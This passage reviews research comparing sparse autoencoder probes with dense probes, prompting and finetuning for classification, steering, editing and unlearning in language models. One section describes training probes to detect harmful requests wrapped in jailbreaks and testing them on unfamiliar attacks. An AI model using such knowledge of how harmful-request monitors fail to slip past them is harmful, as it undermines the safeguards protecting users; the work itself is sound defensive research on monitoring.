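If $P$ is the set of rival methods, $S$ the set of SAE probes, and $m(X)$ the method in a set $X$ with the best validation score, the added value of SAEs on one task is

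$$\Delta = \mathrm{AUC}_{\text{test}}\big(m(P \cup S)\big) - \mathrm{AUC}_{\text{test}}\big(m(P)\big)$$

In an invented example, logistic regression scores 0.90 on the validation data and 0.89 on the test data, while an SAE probe scores 0.91 and 0.87. The user picks the SAE probe because of its higher validation score and loses 0.02 on the test data. On another task, the SAE probe scores 0.86 on validation and 0.85 on test, while logistic regression scores 0.80 and 0.79, so the user gains 0.06 on the test data by picking the SAE probe. On tasks where no SAE probe has the highest validation score, $\Delta$ is zero.

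This measures usefulness more directly than a head-to-head average does. Suppose a dense probe scores 0.90 on each of ten tasks, while an SAE probe scores 0.80 on nine of them and 0.98 on the tenth. The SAE probe trails by about 0.08 on average, but it is still useful, because a user who can tell from validation data that the tenth task suits the SAE will use it there and gain 0.08 on that task.

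Averages can hide real value in this way, but counting wins on the test set can make SAEs look more useful than they are. With 113 tasks and several probes, an SAE probe will beat the dense probe on at least one task by luck. The toolset test therefore counts only wins that a user could have predicted.

If users always chose correctly, $\Delta$ could never be negative, because they could ignore the SAE. A slightly negative average therefore means that wrong choices cancelled out any real gains. Kantamneni and colleagues acknowledge that adding several SAE probes may put SAEs at a disadvantage, since each probe is another chance for a lucky validation score. However, SAE probes also did worse than logistic regression in a direct comparison of averages, so the toolset design did not produce the negative result.

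### Easy and difficult conditions

The toolset test can't be used in two of the difficult conditions, because the validation data no longer resembles the test data. For these, Kantamneni and colleagues compared logistic regression directly with a single SAE probe.

| Condition | What varied | Comparison | Result for SAE probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Nothing; balanced classes, up to 1,024 training examples | Toolset | Chosen on 14 of 113 tasks; average test AUC fell slightly |
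| Scarce data | 2 to 1,024 training examples | Toolset | No meaningful gain at any size |
| Class imbalance | 5 to 95 percent positive examples | Toolset | No meaningful gain at any ratio |
| Label noise | 0 to 50 percent of labels flipped | Direct | Worse on average |
| Distribution shift | Eight tasks with altered test texts | Direct | Often worse |

Kantamneni and colleagues chose SAE probes for up to 40 datasets in some of the difficult conditions. This count overstates the probes' advantage, because most methods get a perfect validation score when there are only a few training examples, and they broke ties in favour of the SAE.

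The results under distribution shift are the most surprising, because a latent that stands for a concept should respond to it in unfamiliar texts. One task asks whether an English sentence contains the phrase "living room". The best latent had an AUC of 0.99 on English text but only 0.64 after Kantamneni and colleagues translated the test sentences into French. They also tested the phrase in 15 other languages, and the latent responded less to each of them than to English and not at all to the French. The latent detected an English phrase, although its automatic description mentions only living rooms and parlours.

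The researchers also tested whether the SAE probes were relying on irrelevant latents. For three of the shifted tasks, they had a language model rank the top eight latents by how relevant their descriptions were, then dropped the low-ranked ones. This raised the AUC by 0.024 and 0.052 on two tasks and failed on the third. The gains were much smaller than the losses from the shift, so most of the problem lay in the latents themselves.

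The main results held on Llama-3.1-8B, except on a few tasks where SAE probes did clearly better. Kantamneni and colleagues also ran the tasks on SAEBench's SAEs for Gemma-2-2B, comparing eight designs published between October 2023 and December 2024. Newer designs did slightly better, but the trend was not statistically significant, even though the sparsity and reconstruction of SAEs had improved considerably over those 14 months.

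### Advantages that disappeared

The project first reached a more favourable conclusion. Kantamneni and Engels published early results on about 60 datasets under the title "SAE Probing: What is it good for? Absolutely something!" Their later post, *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, describes how one advantage after another disappeared when they tried harder to find a good baseline.

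SAE probes at first seemed to do better on some of the noisiest datasets because the researchers had taken the best test score from each group of methods. When they instead chose a method by its validation score, they couldn't reliably tell when the SAE probe would be better.

Another apparent advantage of SAE probes came from using every token instead of only the last. Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic reported in 2024 that SAE probes slightly outperformed ordinary ones on a dataset about biological weapons. They used each latent's highest activation anywhere in the text, and their baseline used the highest value of each coordinate of the activation vector. Taking a maximum makes sense for a latent, which should fire where its concept appears, but much less for a single coordinate, which mixes many concepts. Kantamneni and colleagues found that it works poorly for coordinates.

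They replaced this baseline with a probe that learns which tokens to attend to. With $x_t$ for the activation at token $t$, the probe learns two directions, $q$ and $v$:

$$\text{score} = \sum_t \mathrm{softmax}_t(x_t \cdot q)\,(x_t \cdot v)$$

The first factor gives each token a weight, and the weights add up to 1. The second factor is the evidence for the concept at that token.

SAE probes that used only the last token beat the last-token baselines on 2.2 percent of tasks. Taking maxima over all tokens raised this to 19.6 percent, but it fell to 8.7 percent when the baselines could also use all tokens, through the attention probe. More than half of the apparent gain had therefore come from comparing against baselines limited to the last token. These percentages fit 1, 9 and 4 wins out of 46 tasks, although the paper gives the sample as 60, so the drop from 19.6 to 8.7 percent probably involves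 about five tasks.

An ordinary probe could also have exposed a dataset flaw that the researchers found with an SAE, although SAEs had seemed uniquely good at this task. In a collection of human and AI-written texts, one SAE latent separated the two with an AUC of 0.82 but fired mostly on punctuation. This led the researchers to discover that the AI texts more often ended in a full stop and the human ones in a space. When they later ran the ordinary probe over about 2.8 million tokens of unrelated text, it too responded most to punctuation.

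A similar case involves CoLA, a standard dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. One SAE latent kept disagreeing with the labels, and many of the labels turned out to be wrong. Three language models voted on 1,000 sentences and rejected 25 percent of the labels. Logistic regression also picked out clearly mislabelled sentences. The latent was considerably more accurate than logistic regression on the sentences with rejected labels, but the two were about equally accurate over all the sentences, so the latent must have been less accurate on those whose labels were right.

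In both cases, the researchers first used an SAE to find the fault, then found it with a baseline. Subhash and Josh still consider this kind of work the best current case for SAEs. They doubt their baseline would have worked if the misleading pattern had been only the second or third most important. Existing tools also make it quick to look up what a latent responds to, so a test with a time limit might favour SAEs.

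### Detecting harmful requests

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a comparison on a task with practical value, detecting whether a user is asking a chat model for something harmful. Their results are not fully independent of the 113-dataset study, because Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda worked on both projects and both used Gemma Scope SAEs at layer 20 of a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model.

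Smith and colleagues tested which probes would still work on unfamiliar attacks. They trained the probes on harmful requests from one dataset and ordinary instructions from another, and wrapped some of the harmful requests in jailbreaks, which are texts designed to make a model ignore its safety training. They also turned some harmful-looking requests into innocent ones, for example by asking only how many words the text contained. The out-of-distribution test used other datasets, two jailbreaks absent from the training data, and new innocent tasks such as repeating the text in capitals. The training set had 4,046 examples, the validation set had 1,014, and the out-of-distribution set had 3,850.

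A dense linear probe had an AUC of 1.0 on the training and validation sets and about 0.999 on the unfamiliar data. A single SAE latent did much worse and could not even fit the training set. Probes with roughly 20 latents fit it and worked on new examples of the same kind, but contrary to the researchers' prediction, they lost more accuracy than the dense probe on unfamiliar attacks.

The SAEs may have trailed the dense probe because they were trained on too little chat data. Gemma Scope's training text contained no conversations written by the model, so Smith and colleagues trained the SAEs further on such conversations. This closed only about half of the gap.

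They also trained a dense probe on the SAE's reconstruction $\hat{x}$ instead of the real activation $x$. This probe isn't restricted to a few latents, so any loss in AUC must come from what the reconstruction leaves out or distorts. On familiar data, the loss was at most 0.002 for the original SAE. On unfamiliar data, it was 0.048, or 0.039 after the extra training. With the original SAE's reconstruction, the probe would rank a harmful prompt from the unfamiliar data below a harmless one about one time in 20, compared with about one in 1,000 with the raw activation. Part of the SAEs' problem is therefore that their reconstructions lose information, which a better choice of latents could not restore.

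The dense probe was nearly perfect on this task, so an SAE could have beaten it only slightly. The task can show that SAEs do worse than the probe, but it is poorly suited to testing whether they do better.

SAEs also helped the dense probe indirectly. While inspecting latents, Smith and colleagues noticed that one of the best was a question-mark detector, which worked because only the harmless dataset contained questions. They removed this and other formatting differences before the final comparison. Otherwise, the dense probe might have learned the same shortcuts and generalised worse. The researchers think they could have found the problems without SAEs, but aren't sure they would have.

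Because of this result and similar ones elsewhere, the team gave fundamental SAE research a lower priority. They kept SAEs as one tool among several and stressed that no single negative result should change anyone's mind much.

### Favourable results and newer comparisons

Gallifant, Chen and colleagues, in *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability*, report the opposite result on safety-related classification. SAE features reached a macro F1 (the F1 score averaged over classes) above 0.8 and outperformed both the model's hidden states and word counts. Their method pools latents over all tokens and can reduce each latent to on or off.

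Kantamneni and colleagues reply that the competing probes in that study were given only one token. They also found, in their own multi-token test, that recording only whether each latent was on or off did worse than using its actual value. The reply is fair, since a probe given the whole text has an advantage whether or not it uses an SAE. But it doesn't show what a strong multi-token probe would score on Gallifant and colleagues' tasks.

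Goodfire, an interpretability company, argues that evaluations with clean labels and little distribution shift may underestimate how well SAE probes work in practice. It argues this in an account of its work detecting personal data for Rakuten, so it has a commercial interest in the claim. The 113-dataset study did include wrong labels and shifted texts, which weakens the objection. However, the study flipped labels at random, and real annotators tend to make systematic mistakes.

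Real monitoring may also involve far fewer positive examples than earlier studies allowed for. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, note that previous work either shrank both classes equally or stopped at about 5 percent positive examples. They trained spam detectors with as few as one positive example and 1,750 negatives, and gave their SAE probes 1,024 latents to strengthen them. When a language model wrote extra positive examples, the SAE probes kept improving at 10 or 20 times the original number, while linear probes' gains tapered off. This result favours SAEs only modestly, because it concerns how much each probe gains from synthetic data and not which one is more accurate.

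The gap between latents and probes also appears outside language models. *Probing and steering biology across Boltz-1s trunk-diffusion boundary* (2026) compares them on Boltz-1, which predicts protein structure. An ordinary supervised probe detected helices with an F1 of 0.85 and strands with 0.82, while the best single latent for each scored 0.73 and 0.51. A probe on all the latents recovered about 97 percent of the ordinary probe's F1 in the main part of the model and about 82 percent in the part that generates the structure.

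Some researchers try to close this gap through training. *ProbeSAE* is a set of SAEs fine-tuned to bring sparse probes closer to dense ones on toxicity and sentiment. Its developers also released matching SAEs that had the same extra training without the classification term, which is the right control. But this approach needs labels for the concept, which removes the main reason for preferring an SAE to a probe.

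*Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) argues that linear probes, like SAEs, fail on new combinations of familiar concepts. In its toy example, the training data pairs concept 1 with concept 2 and concept 2 with concept 3, and the test pairs 1 with 3. When there are more concepts than dimensions, linear probes fail on the new pair, and so do SAEs, even with full supervision. Sparse coding, which infers the active concepts separately for each input, succeeds. Dense probes are currently the strongest baseline and outperform SAEs, but they may not be the best possible method.

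### The 113 tasks as part of SAEBench

After the study, developers turned its code into a Python package, *SAE Probes Benchmark*, that accepts any SAE in a common format. SAEBench later added it as the "sae-probes" evaluation, which was the steadier of the two probing tests in Chanin's audit. Seven of the study's 113 datasets, covering product reviews, programming languages and news topics, had come from SAEBench.

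The package can also score dense probes, but with a separate function. The main function scores an SAE on every task, while the second trains probes on the raw activations and saves the results in a different folder. The documentation presents the first as the standard use, so someone who follows it gets only SAE scores. The documentation does not specify whether SAEBench also runs the second function or shows the two sets of results together.

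As a result, a study designed to measure usefulness can easily become another ranking of SAEs. The documented functions offer only the ordinary, scarce-data and imbalanced conditions, not the toolset test. Still, both functions save their results per dataset in the same format, so putting a dense score next to each SAE score would take little work.

*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) is one example of how to report SAE results alongside baselines. For text classification with 20 selected latents, it also gives results on the same data for probes on the whole activation (a rival method), the first principal component alone (a raw-basis baseline), and 20 random active latents (a control).

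Dense-probe scores would not correct every problem with the tasks. On the three news-topic datasets, the best single latent in a Gemma Scope SAE has an AUC of about 0.99, but Kantamneni and colleagues list it as separating the texts by length. An SAE could score nearly perfectly on these tasks without a latent for any news topic, and a dense probe could also rely on text length.

### Whether the comparison is fair to SAEs

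In a comment on the post by Subhash and Josh, Demian Till objected to using one layer for every task. The researchers had chosen layer 20 because the baselines did best there on average. The model may represent some concepts in a few clean directions at another layer but not at layer 20. A dense probe can compensate by combining many weakly related features, but a probe with 16 latents cannot. Till suggested including every method at several layers in the toolset.

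A commenter in the thread agreed that the fixed layer somewhat favours dense probes but doubted that it made a big difference. Nobody seems to have run the larger test on these datasets, so the objection is unresolved. It also applies to SAEBench, whose own SAEs cover one layer per model, and Tyagi and Heimersheim list the same restriction as a limitation of their study. But the restriction can't explain every failure, because the living-room latent was nearly perfect at layer 20 until the language changed.

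Till also argued that even an ideal SAE might do worse than an ordinary probe. A concept such as logical entailment may have no direction of its own at any layer, or may consist of many simpler features. In either case, a few latents would not capture it. Kantamneni and colleagues accept that the model's true features might offer only a mild advantage. Smith and colleagues say they are now less sure that an ideal SAE should beat a linear probe on harmful intent.

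For the simple concepts in SynthSAEBench, the oracle SAE beats the logistic-regression probes, while trained SAEs fall well short of them. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that the bottleneck is the SAEs and their training. That conclusion doesn't extend to entailment or harmful intent, where the problem may instead be that a short list of latents isn't enough.

The objection about discovery applies here too, and a participant in the same thread agreed that the results matter little to someone who only wants to find unknown concepts. A companion study to the Boltz-1 work found latents for functional patterns, including one in kinases, that are missing from SwissProt, a standard protein database. This and the question-mark latent at DeepMind are real but anecdotal evidence of discovery. Anyone who has a named concept and labels for it should still start with an ordinary probe.

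Defenders of SAEBench can also say that its one-latent score was never a claim to the best accuracy. The score shows how far an SAE has concentrated a concept in one place, and that matters to someone who wants to inspect or edit the concept. This is a good reason to keep the metric, but the dense score is needed here too. Write $A_1$ for the score of the best single latent, $A_{\text{all}}$ for a probe on all the latents, and $A_{\text{dense}}$ for a probe on the raw activation. Then

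$$A_{\text{dense}} - A_1 = (A_{\text{dense}} - A_{\text{all}}) + (A_{\text{all}} - A_1)$$

The first bracket is roughly the information that the SAE lost, and the second is what it kept but scattered over several latents. For strands in Boltz-1, the dense probe scores 0.82 and the best latent 0.51. If the 97 percent average holds for strands, a probe on all the latents scores about 0.80, which means the SAE lost only 0.02 and scattered 0.29. Nobody could tell from the 0.51 alone whether the SAE had scattered the concept, the SAE had discarded it, or the model had never represented it.

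## Steering and editing: autoencoders against other methods

Steering and editing change a model's activations to alter its output, whereas a probe only reads them. An SAE that does worse than a probe at classification could still be good at steering or editing, so these uses need their own comparison with rival methods.

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) is the main comparison of SAEs with prompting, finetuning and several simpler ways of finding a direction. It tests every concept twice, once for detecting it in a text and once for making the model write about it.

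### How AxBench makes and scores its tasks

The concepts come from Neuronpedia, a public website that lists SAE latents with automatically written descriptions. Wu and colleagues sampled 500 descriptions for each of four Gemma Scope SAEs, at layers 10 and 20 of Gemma-2-2B and layers 20 and 31 of Gemma-2-9B. They used the instruction-tuned versions of both models.

This gives SAEs an advantage, because every concept in the test already has a latent that is supposed to represent it. A user's own concept may not have one. The advantage also depends on how accurate the latent descriptions are, and a wrong description hurts only the SAE, since the other methods learn the concept from examples.

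For each concept, Wu and colleagues built a small labelled dataset with the help of GPT-4o-mini:

1. GPT-4o-mini decides whether the concept belongs to ordinary text, code or mathematics, and the researchers draw instructions of that kind.
2. GPT-4o-mini answers 72 instructions in a way that works the concept in. These are the positive examples.
3. Gemma answers 72 other instructions normally. These are the negative examples.
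4. For the test set only, GPT-4o-mini also writes hard negatives, which use a related word in an unrelated sense. For a concept about river banks, a hard negative might mention a savings bank.

The training data costs about $0.008 per concept. Different models wrote the positive and negative training examples, so a supervised method could learn to recognise GPT-4o-mini's style along with the concept. The hard negatives limit how much recognising the style helps, because GPT-4o-mini wrote those too.

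In the detection task, each method scores every token, and the benchmark pools these scores into one per passage and calculates the AUC. The steering score is the harmonic mean of a language model's ratings for concept, relevance and fluency, as in Wang and colleagues' study of interpretability and steering.

An answer rated 2, 2 and 1 scores 1.5, but one rated 2, 2 and 0 scores zero. Fluent text that ignores the concept therefore scores zero, as does a stream of repeated concept words. For each concept, Wu and colleagues generated answers to ten instructions at 14 steering strengths. They used five of the instructions to choose the best strength and reported the score on the other five.

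### The contestants

Most of the contestants steer by adding a single direction $w$ to the activation of every token:

$$x' = x + \alpha w$$

Here $\alpha$ is the strength, and nearly all the methods fix the length of $w$ at 1. They differ in where $w$ comes from:

- An SAE supplies the decoder direction of the latent whose description defines the concept. In a second version, which the paper calls SAE-A, the researchers ignore the description and use the latent that best separates the training examples.
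- Difference-in-means (DiffMean) subtracts the average activation on negative examples from the average on positive ones.
- A linear probe supplies the weights it learned for telling the two classes apart.
- ReFT-r1, which Wu and colleagues introduce, trains one direction to detect the concept and produce it.

ReFT-r1 first computes a detection score for each token, $a_i = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_i \cdot w)$. It then averages the $k$ highest scores in the text, multiplies $w$ by that average, and adds the result to every token's representation. Training adjusts $w$ so that the altered model gives more probability to the positive examples, with a penalty on detection scores outside the top $k$. This trains the same direction both to detect the concept in a few tokens and to make the model write about it.

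These methods all steer in the same way, so differences in their scores come from the choice of direction.

Other methods in the comparison don't use a fixed direction. For prompting, GPT-4o-mini wrote an instruction for Gemma to include the concept in its answers, and the researchers placed it before each request. They also finetuned Gemma on the positive examples, either by updating all its weights or by using LoRA or LoReFT, which train only a small number of added parameters.

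### What AxBench found

The table shows averages over the four layers, with detection measured by AUC and steering scored from 0 to 2. It omits a few weaker methods.

| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoReFT | not tested | 0.741 |
| LoRA | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| DiffMean | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE, latent chosen by description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
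| SAE, latent chosen with labels | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Principal component of the positive examples | 0.652 | 0.105 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | not applicable |

Full finetuning scored 0.676 on steering, but Wu and colleagues tried it only on the smaller model and 20 concepts.

On detection, choosing the latent with labels instead of by its description closes 90 percent of the gap to DiffMean. Most of the SAE's poor result therefore comes from poor matches between latents and descriptions. Both methods used the same 144 examples, so the remaining gap of 0.025 is a like-for-like difference. Counting words does almost as well as the latent chosen with labels, so this task is a weaker test of what a method can extract from activations than the harder datasets of Kantamneni and colleagues. When Wu and colleagues added 3,600 negative examples, leaving about one positive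 in a hundred, the ranking of the methods barely changed.

The SAE latents that detect a concept best, chosen using labels, steer slightly worse than those chosen by their descriptions. The linear probe is nearly the best detector but one of the worst methods for steering. A small example shows how a good detector can steer badly. Suppose one coordinate of the activation holds the concept plus some noise, and a second coordinate holds the same noise alone. The best detector subtracts the second from the first, so its direction is $(1, -1)$. But the concept changes only the first coordinate, so the right direction for producing it is $(1, 0)$. Adding the detector's direction would also lower the second coordinate, which the concept doesn't affect.

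Prompting beat the described SAE latent on 94.5 percent of concepts, with ties counted as half a win. Its advantage grew with model size, as its score rose from about 0.7 on Gemma-2-2B to more than 1.0 on Gemma-2-9B while the SAEs stayed between 0.14 and 0.19 on both. DiffMean beat SAEs on only 58.7 percent of concepts, and both methods scored too low to satisfy many users.

The SAEs for the smaller model had a handicap because Google had trained them on the version without instruction tuning. This probably mattered little, since the 9B SAEs were trained on the tuned model and did no better. The steering method didn't put the SAEs at a disadvantage either. Wu and colleagues steered by adding a latent's direction, but they also tried clamping the latent, which means setting its activation to a fixed value, as Anthropic's researchers usually do. Clamping lowered the average score from 0.165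 to 0.088.

Unlike the other methods, the SAEs did not need labelled examples. This advantage matters less for steering than for finding unknown concepts. A person who wants to steer a model has to know what to steer it towards, and a language model can then write the examples for less than a cent. Wu and colleagues also trained Gemma-2-2B to turn a written description directly into a ReFT-r1 direction. After this training, the model needs no examples for a new concept. On concepts it had not seen, its directions scored 0.415 and 0.466 at layer 20 of the two models, compared with 0.151 and 0.191 for the SAEs.

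The more serious objection is that AxBench scores the SAE and its Neuronpedia descriptions together. A latent might steer well towards something its description doesn't mention. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the descriptions often concern single words and miss broader ideas, and that this partly explains the SAEs' poor results. Two later papers try to separate the latents from their descriptions.

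### Choosing latents by their effect on the output

Neuronpedia describes each latent based on the texts that activate it. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, argue that this is the wrong evidence for choosing latents to steer with, because some latents mainly respond to the model's input and others mainly affect its output.

Their method starts with the logit lens, which multiplies a latent's decoder direction by the model's output matrix to see which tokens the direction favours. They keep the top 20. Then they give the model a neutral opening, "In my experience,", amplify the latent strongly, and look at the highest-ranked of those 20 tokens. With $r$ for that token's rank, $p$ for its probability and $|V|$ for the size of the vocabulary, they compute

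$$P = \left(1 - \frac{r}{|V|}\right) p$$

The output score is $P$ with the latent amplified minus $P$ without amplification. Computing it takes one run of the model per latent and requires no examples of any concept. A corresponding input score measures how often the tokens that most activate the latent are among the same 20.

One latent at layer 8 of Gemma-2-2B fires on the word "primary" and has an input score of 0.82, but its output score is almost zero. Amplifying it moderately does nothing useful, and amplifying it further makes the model repeat "school", as if continuing the phrase "primary school". A latent at layer 22 has an input score of zero and an output score of 0.81. Its top tokens are forms of "hair", and amplifying it by the right amount makes the model write a coherent sentence about a girl with messy hair.

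Arad and colleagues measured input and output scores for 100 random latents in every layer of the two Gemma models. High input scores were common in the early layers and high output scores in the late ones, and few latents had both. Keeping only latents with an output score of at least 0.9 roughly doubled how often the steered text contained the expected tokens. Some of this gain is expected, because the output score and this measure of success use the same 20 tokens. But random subsets of the same size showed no significant gain, and the filter still helped when the researchers looked only at late layers.

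AxBench is the more independent test because a language model judges the text. Arad and colleagues used the 1,000 pairs of concepts and latents from Gemma-2-9B. The scores below for the other methods are those published by Wu and colleagues.

| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE, as published in AxBench | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE, rerun without a filter | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE, output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
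| ReFT-r1 | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| LoRA | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| Prompting | 1.075 | 1.072 |

Arad and colleagues describe the result as a twofold to threefold improvement that makes SAEs competitive with supervised methods. Part of that improvement appeared when they reran the SAE without their filter. At layer 31, the rerun raised the score from 0.140 to 0.387, three-quarters of the total gain. At layer 20, it accounts for a little under a third. The researchers suggest that they may have drawn different instructions, or that the language model acting as judge may be unstable. Either could also have changed the scores of ReFT-r1 and LoRA, but they did not rerun those methods. At layer 31, the filtered SAE leads ReFT-r1 by 0.069, much less than the unexplained increase of 0.247 from the rerun.

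The filter also changes which concepts are included in the SAE's average. Each concept in this test is paired with one latent, so removing the latent removes the concept from that average, while the other methods' averages still cover all 500 concepts at each layer. Suppose an SAE scores 0.6 on 100 easy concepts and 0.2 on 400 hard ones, while another method scores 0.8 and 0.425, for an average of 0.5. If the filter keeps only the easy concepts for the SAE, its average rises to 0.6 and it appears to beat the other method, even though it scores lower on every concept.

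Filtering may have left easier concepts, although nothing proves that it did. Concepts that correspond to a few obvious tokens, like "hair", may well be easier for every method. Scoring the other methods on only the surviving concepts would settle the question. The comparison with supervised methods is therefore not like for like. The comparison between weaker and stronger filters is better supported, but the average doesn't always rise with the threshold. At layer 20, raising the threshold from 0.001 to 0.01 lowered the average from 0.373 to 0.338.

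The paper states that SAEs reach 90.7 percent of the best method's performance at layer 20, but this figure fits a comparison with LoRA. The filtered SAE reaches 87 percent of ReFT-r1's performance and 51 percent of prompting's.

The output score is still useful to someone who has an SAE, because it identifies latents that are unlikely to work with little compute. They could then look for a different latent for the same concept or write a prompt instead. The AxBench experiment doesn't measure how much this search would help, since it never replaces a rejected latent.

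*Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports experiments across several tasks and steering methods in which the latents most strongly correlated with a behaviour were often not the best set for steering. Latents whose directions resemble a probe's direction tended to steer about equally well, even when their correlation scores were not among the highest. The paper connects this with feature splitting, and suggests that if an SAE has divided a concept among several latents, a user should gather those latents. Finding them this way requires a probe, and anyone with the data to train one could also use that data for DiffMean or ReFT-r1.

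### Replacing the descriptions with human labels

In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) answer AxBench more directly. They claim in the full title that SAEs can outperform simple baselines. They match latents with tags that people had put on their own posts, instead of asking a language model to describe each latent. The posts come from 11 question-and-answer forums on Stack Exchange, on subjects from cooking to law.

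For each latent, they measure the share of tokens in a post on which it fires. If the share exceeds a threshold, the latent predicts that the post has a certain tag. They then compare these predictions with the real tags using a modified F1 score:

$$F = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + \omega\,FP + FN}, \qquad \omega = \frac{(1-\pi_0)\,\pi}{\pi_0\,(1-\pi)}$$

$TP$, $FP$ and $FN$ are the numbers of true positives, false positives and false negatives, and $\pi$ is the share of posts with the tag. Treating every tag as if its frequency were $\pi_0$ puts common and rare tags on the same scale. Jørgensen and Hansen set $\pi_0$ to 0.001. For a tag on one percent of posts, $\omega$ is then about 10, so a false positive counts about ten times as much as a false negative. This favours high thresholds, at which a latent picks out only the posts where its subject comes up repeatedly.

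They drop tags with fewer than 50 posts and latents with an output score below 0.001, then keep the 50 best matches per forum. They steer Gemma-2-9B at layers 17 and 32 by clamping one latent at a time, with 20 instructions and 20 possible strengths for each match. They tuned the procedure on layer 32 and seven of the forums, so layer 17 and the other four forums provide a fairer test.

On several forums, the SAEs' overall scores were about as high as the LoRA score that Wu and colleagues had published, but prompting still scored higher. Jørgensen and Hansen acknowledge this and call prompting a baseline that is likely hard to match.

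Several things changed at once between AxBench and this study. The labels are short tags written by people, the latents are the best matches from a very large number of candidates, and the supervision comes from thousands of tagged posts. The concepts are also different, which makes the comparison with LoRA unreliable. Jørgensen and Hansen took LoRA's score from AxBench, where it was measured on other concepts and layers. They reran prompting on the new concepts, and its scores rose too, perhaps because a simple tag is easier for Gemma to interpret than a long description. LoRA might have improved for the same reason.

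They tested SAEs and prompting on the same concepts and instructions, so the comparison is like for like. The paper's most informative result is that SAEs came close to prompting when rated only on whether the concept was present. The remaining gap in the overall score is probably due to relevance and fluency, since steering with a latent brings its subject into the text but makes the rest of the answer worse. Jørgensen and Hansen describe steering with latents as controlled damage to the model, which makes the method less useful in production.

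They also tested which parts of the procedure mattered. The latents it selected steered better than random ones even with their original Neuronpedia descriptions, so some of the improvement comes from choosing good latents rather than relabelling them. The output score helped only modestly, whereas Arad and colleagues found a large effect. This may be because latents that match a human tag well already tend to steer well. SAEs with a high L0 did about as well as very sparse ones with an L0 near 10, whereas Wang and colleagues had found that interpretability predicted steering performance well mainly in sparse SAEs.

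One of Jørgensen and Hansen's explanations for the difference from AxBench is mistaken. They write that Wu and colleagues used one steering strength for all latents, but the AxBench paper describes choosing a strength for each concept. Two other results limit how widely their conclusion applies. They could not steer Llama-3.1-8B well with the public SAEs for that model. They also found that the judge gave a concept rating of zero to some answers that clearly matched the intended subject, an error that could affect any method.

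Neither reply refutes AxBench's main finding. SAEs score considerably higher than 0.165 on steering when the latents are well chosen, and they may rival some forms of finetuning, but nobody has shown that they match prompting.

### Whether prompting is a fair opponent

A method that can't beat a plain English prompt isn't worth the extra work. Jørgensen and Hansen remark that the comparison with prompting can seem unfair, since developers had trained Gemma to follow instructions, but this matters little when judging usefulness because users get the model already trained.

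A stronger objection is that the choice of task favours prompting, since prompts are best at requests such as asking a model to mention baseball. Wu and colleagues motivate steering partly by the weaknesses of prompting and finetuning, including jailbreaks that get around them, yet their benchmark doesn't test whether steering holds up when a user tries to override it. It also tests only adding concepts, although suppressing a behaviour may be harder to do with an instruction.

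SAEs have done well on a suppression task. Wu and colleagues cite a 2024 case study, published by Tilde Research, that used SAEs to stop a model from writing regular expressions in its code. The SAEs gave the best available trade-off between controlling the model and preserving its abilities. One case study is weak evidence, but it suggests that a broader steering benchmark should include tasks where prompting tends to fail.

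Steering can also test interpretations of latents, which Jørgensen and Hansen consider its most promising use. If amplifying a latent labelled "baseball" makes the model write about baseball, the label describes what the latent does as well as where it fires. Prompting can't provide this check because it gives no information about any particular latent.

### Editing one attribute and leaving the rest

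Editing requires more precision than steering because it must leave the other attributes unchanged. In SAEBench's version of RAVEL, one supervised method scores 0.87, which serves as the ceiling. How to interpret the gap between this method and an SAE depends on how each makes the edit.

In the example of moving Paris to Japan, let $x_b$ be the activation for Paris and $x_s$ the one for Tokyo, with $h_b$ and $h_s$ for their latents. SAEBench trains a mask $m$ of zeros and ones, and the edited activation is

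$$x' = W_D\big[(1-m)\odot h_b + m \odot h_s\big] + b_D$$

where $\odot$ multiplies the lists entry by entry. Wherever the mask is 1, the latent takes its value from Tokyo. The directions in $W_D$ stay as the SAE learned them, so training can only choose among them.

Distributed alignment search, the family of methods to which the ceiling belongs, learns the directions themselves. In its basic form, with the learned directions as the rows of a matrix $R$, all perpendicular and of length 1,

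$$x' = x_b + R^\top R\,(x_s - x_b)$$

Suppose a single direction $r$ represents country, and Paris has the value −1 along it while Tokyo has 3. The edit adds $4r$ to the activation for Paris and changes nothing else.

Both methods need labelled examples, and a mask over 65,536 latents has about as many trainable parameters as a matrix of 28 directions in Gemma-2-2B. The comparison therefore measures how much a user loses by choosing from the SAE's directions instead of learning new ones. It doesn't test whether SAEs can edit facts without labels.

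Part of the loss comes from reconstruction, because the SAE replaces the whole activation with an approximation, whereas editing along the learned directions leaves the rest of the activation unchanged. Adding the reconstruction error back doesn't help here, perhaps because the error contains information about the original city that counteracts the edit.

A mask that copies everything turns Paris into Tokyo and scores about 0.5, the same as a mask that copies nothing, so only scores above 0.5 indicate useful editing. If the two results are comparable, the Gemma Scope SAE that Chanin scored at 0.706 covered about 56 percent of the distance from 0.5 to the ceiling.

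A ceiling alone isn't enough to determine how much of that 56 percent is due to the SAE. Karvonen and colleagues also tested principal components, but they report no score for the same trained mask applied to neurons or to the residual stream's own channels. If either scored close to 0.7, the supervised mask would account for most of the result. That comparison is worth running because one of the near-frozen SAEs of Korznikov and colleagues tied with a fully trained SAE on RAVEL.

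## Unlearning and bias removal: autoencoders against other methods

SAEBench's unlearning and bias-removal tasks come from two 2024 papers. Both papers compared SAEs with methods that don't use SAEs, but the SAEBench paper reports hardly any of those comparisons.

### How SAEBench scores unlearning

The unlearning task uses WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions on knowledge that could help someone build weapons. Karvonen and colleagues use the biology part. The forget set is 1,024 passages of related biology text, and the retain set is 1,024 passages from Wikipedia. The code then does the following:

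1. It drops every latent that fires on more than a certain share of the retain set's tokens (0.1 or 1 percent).
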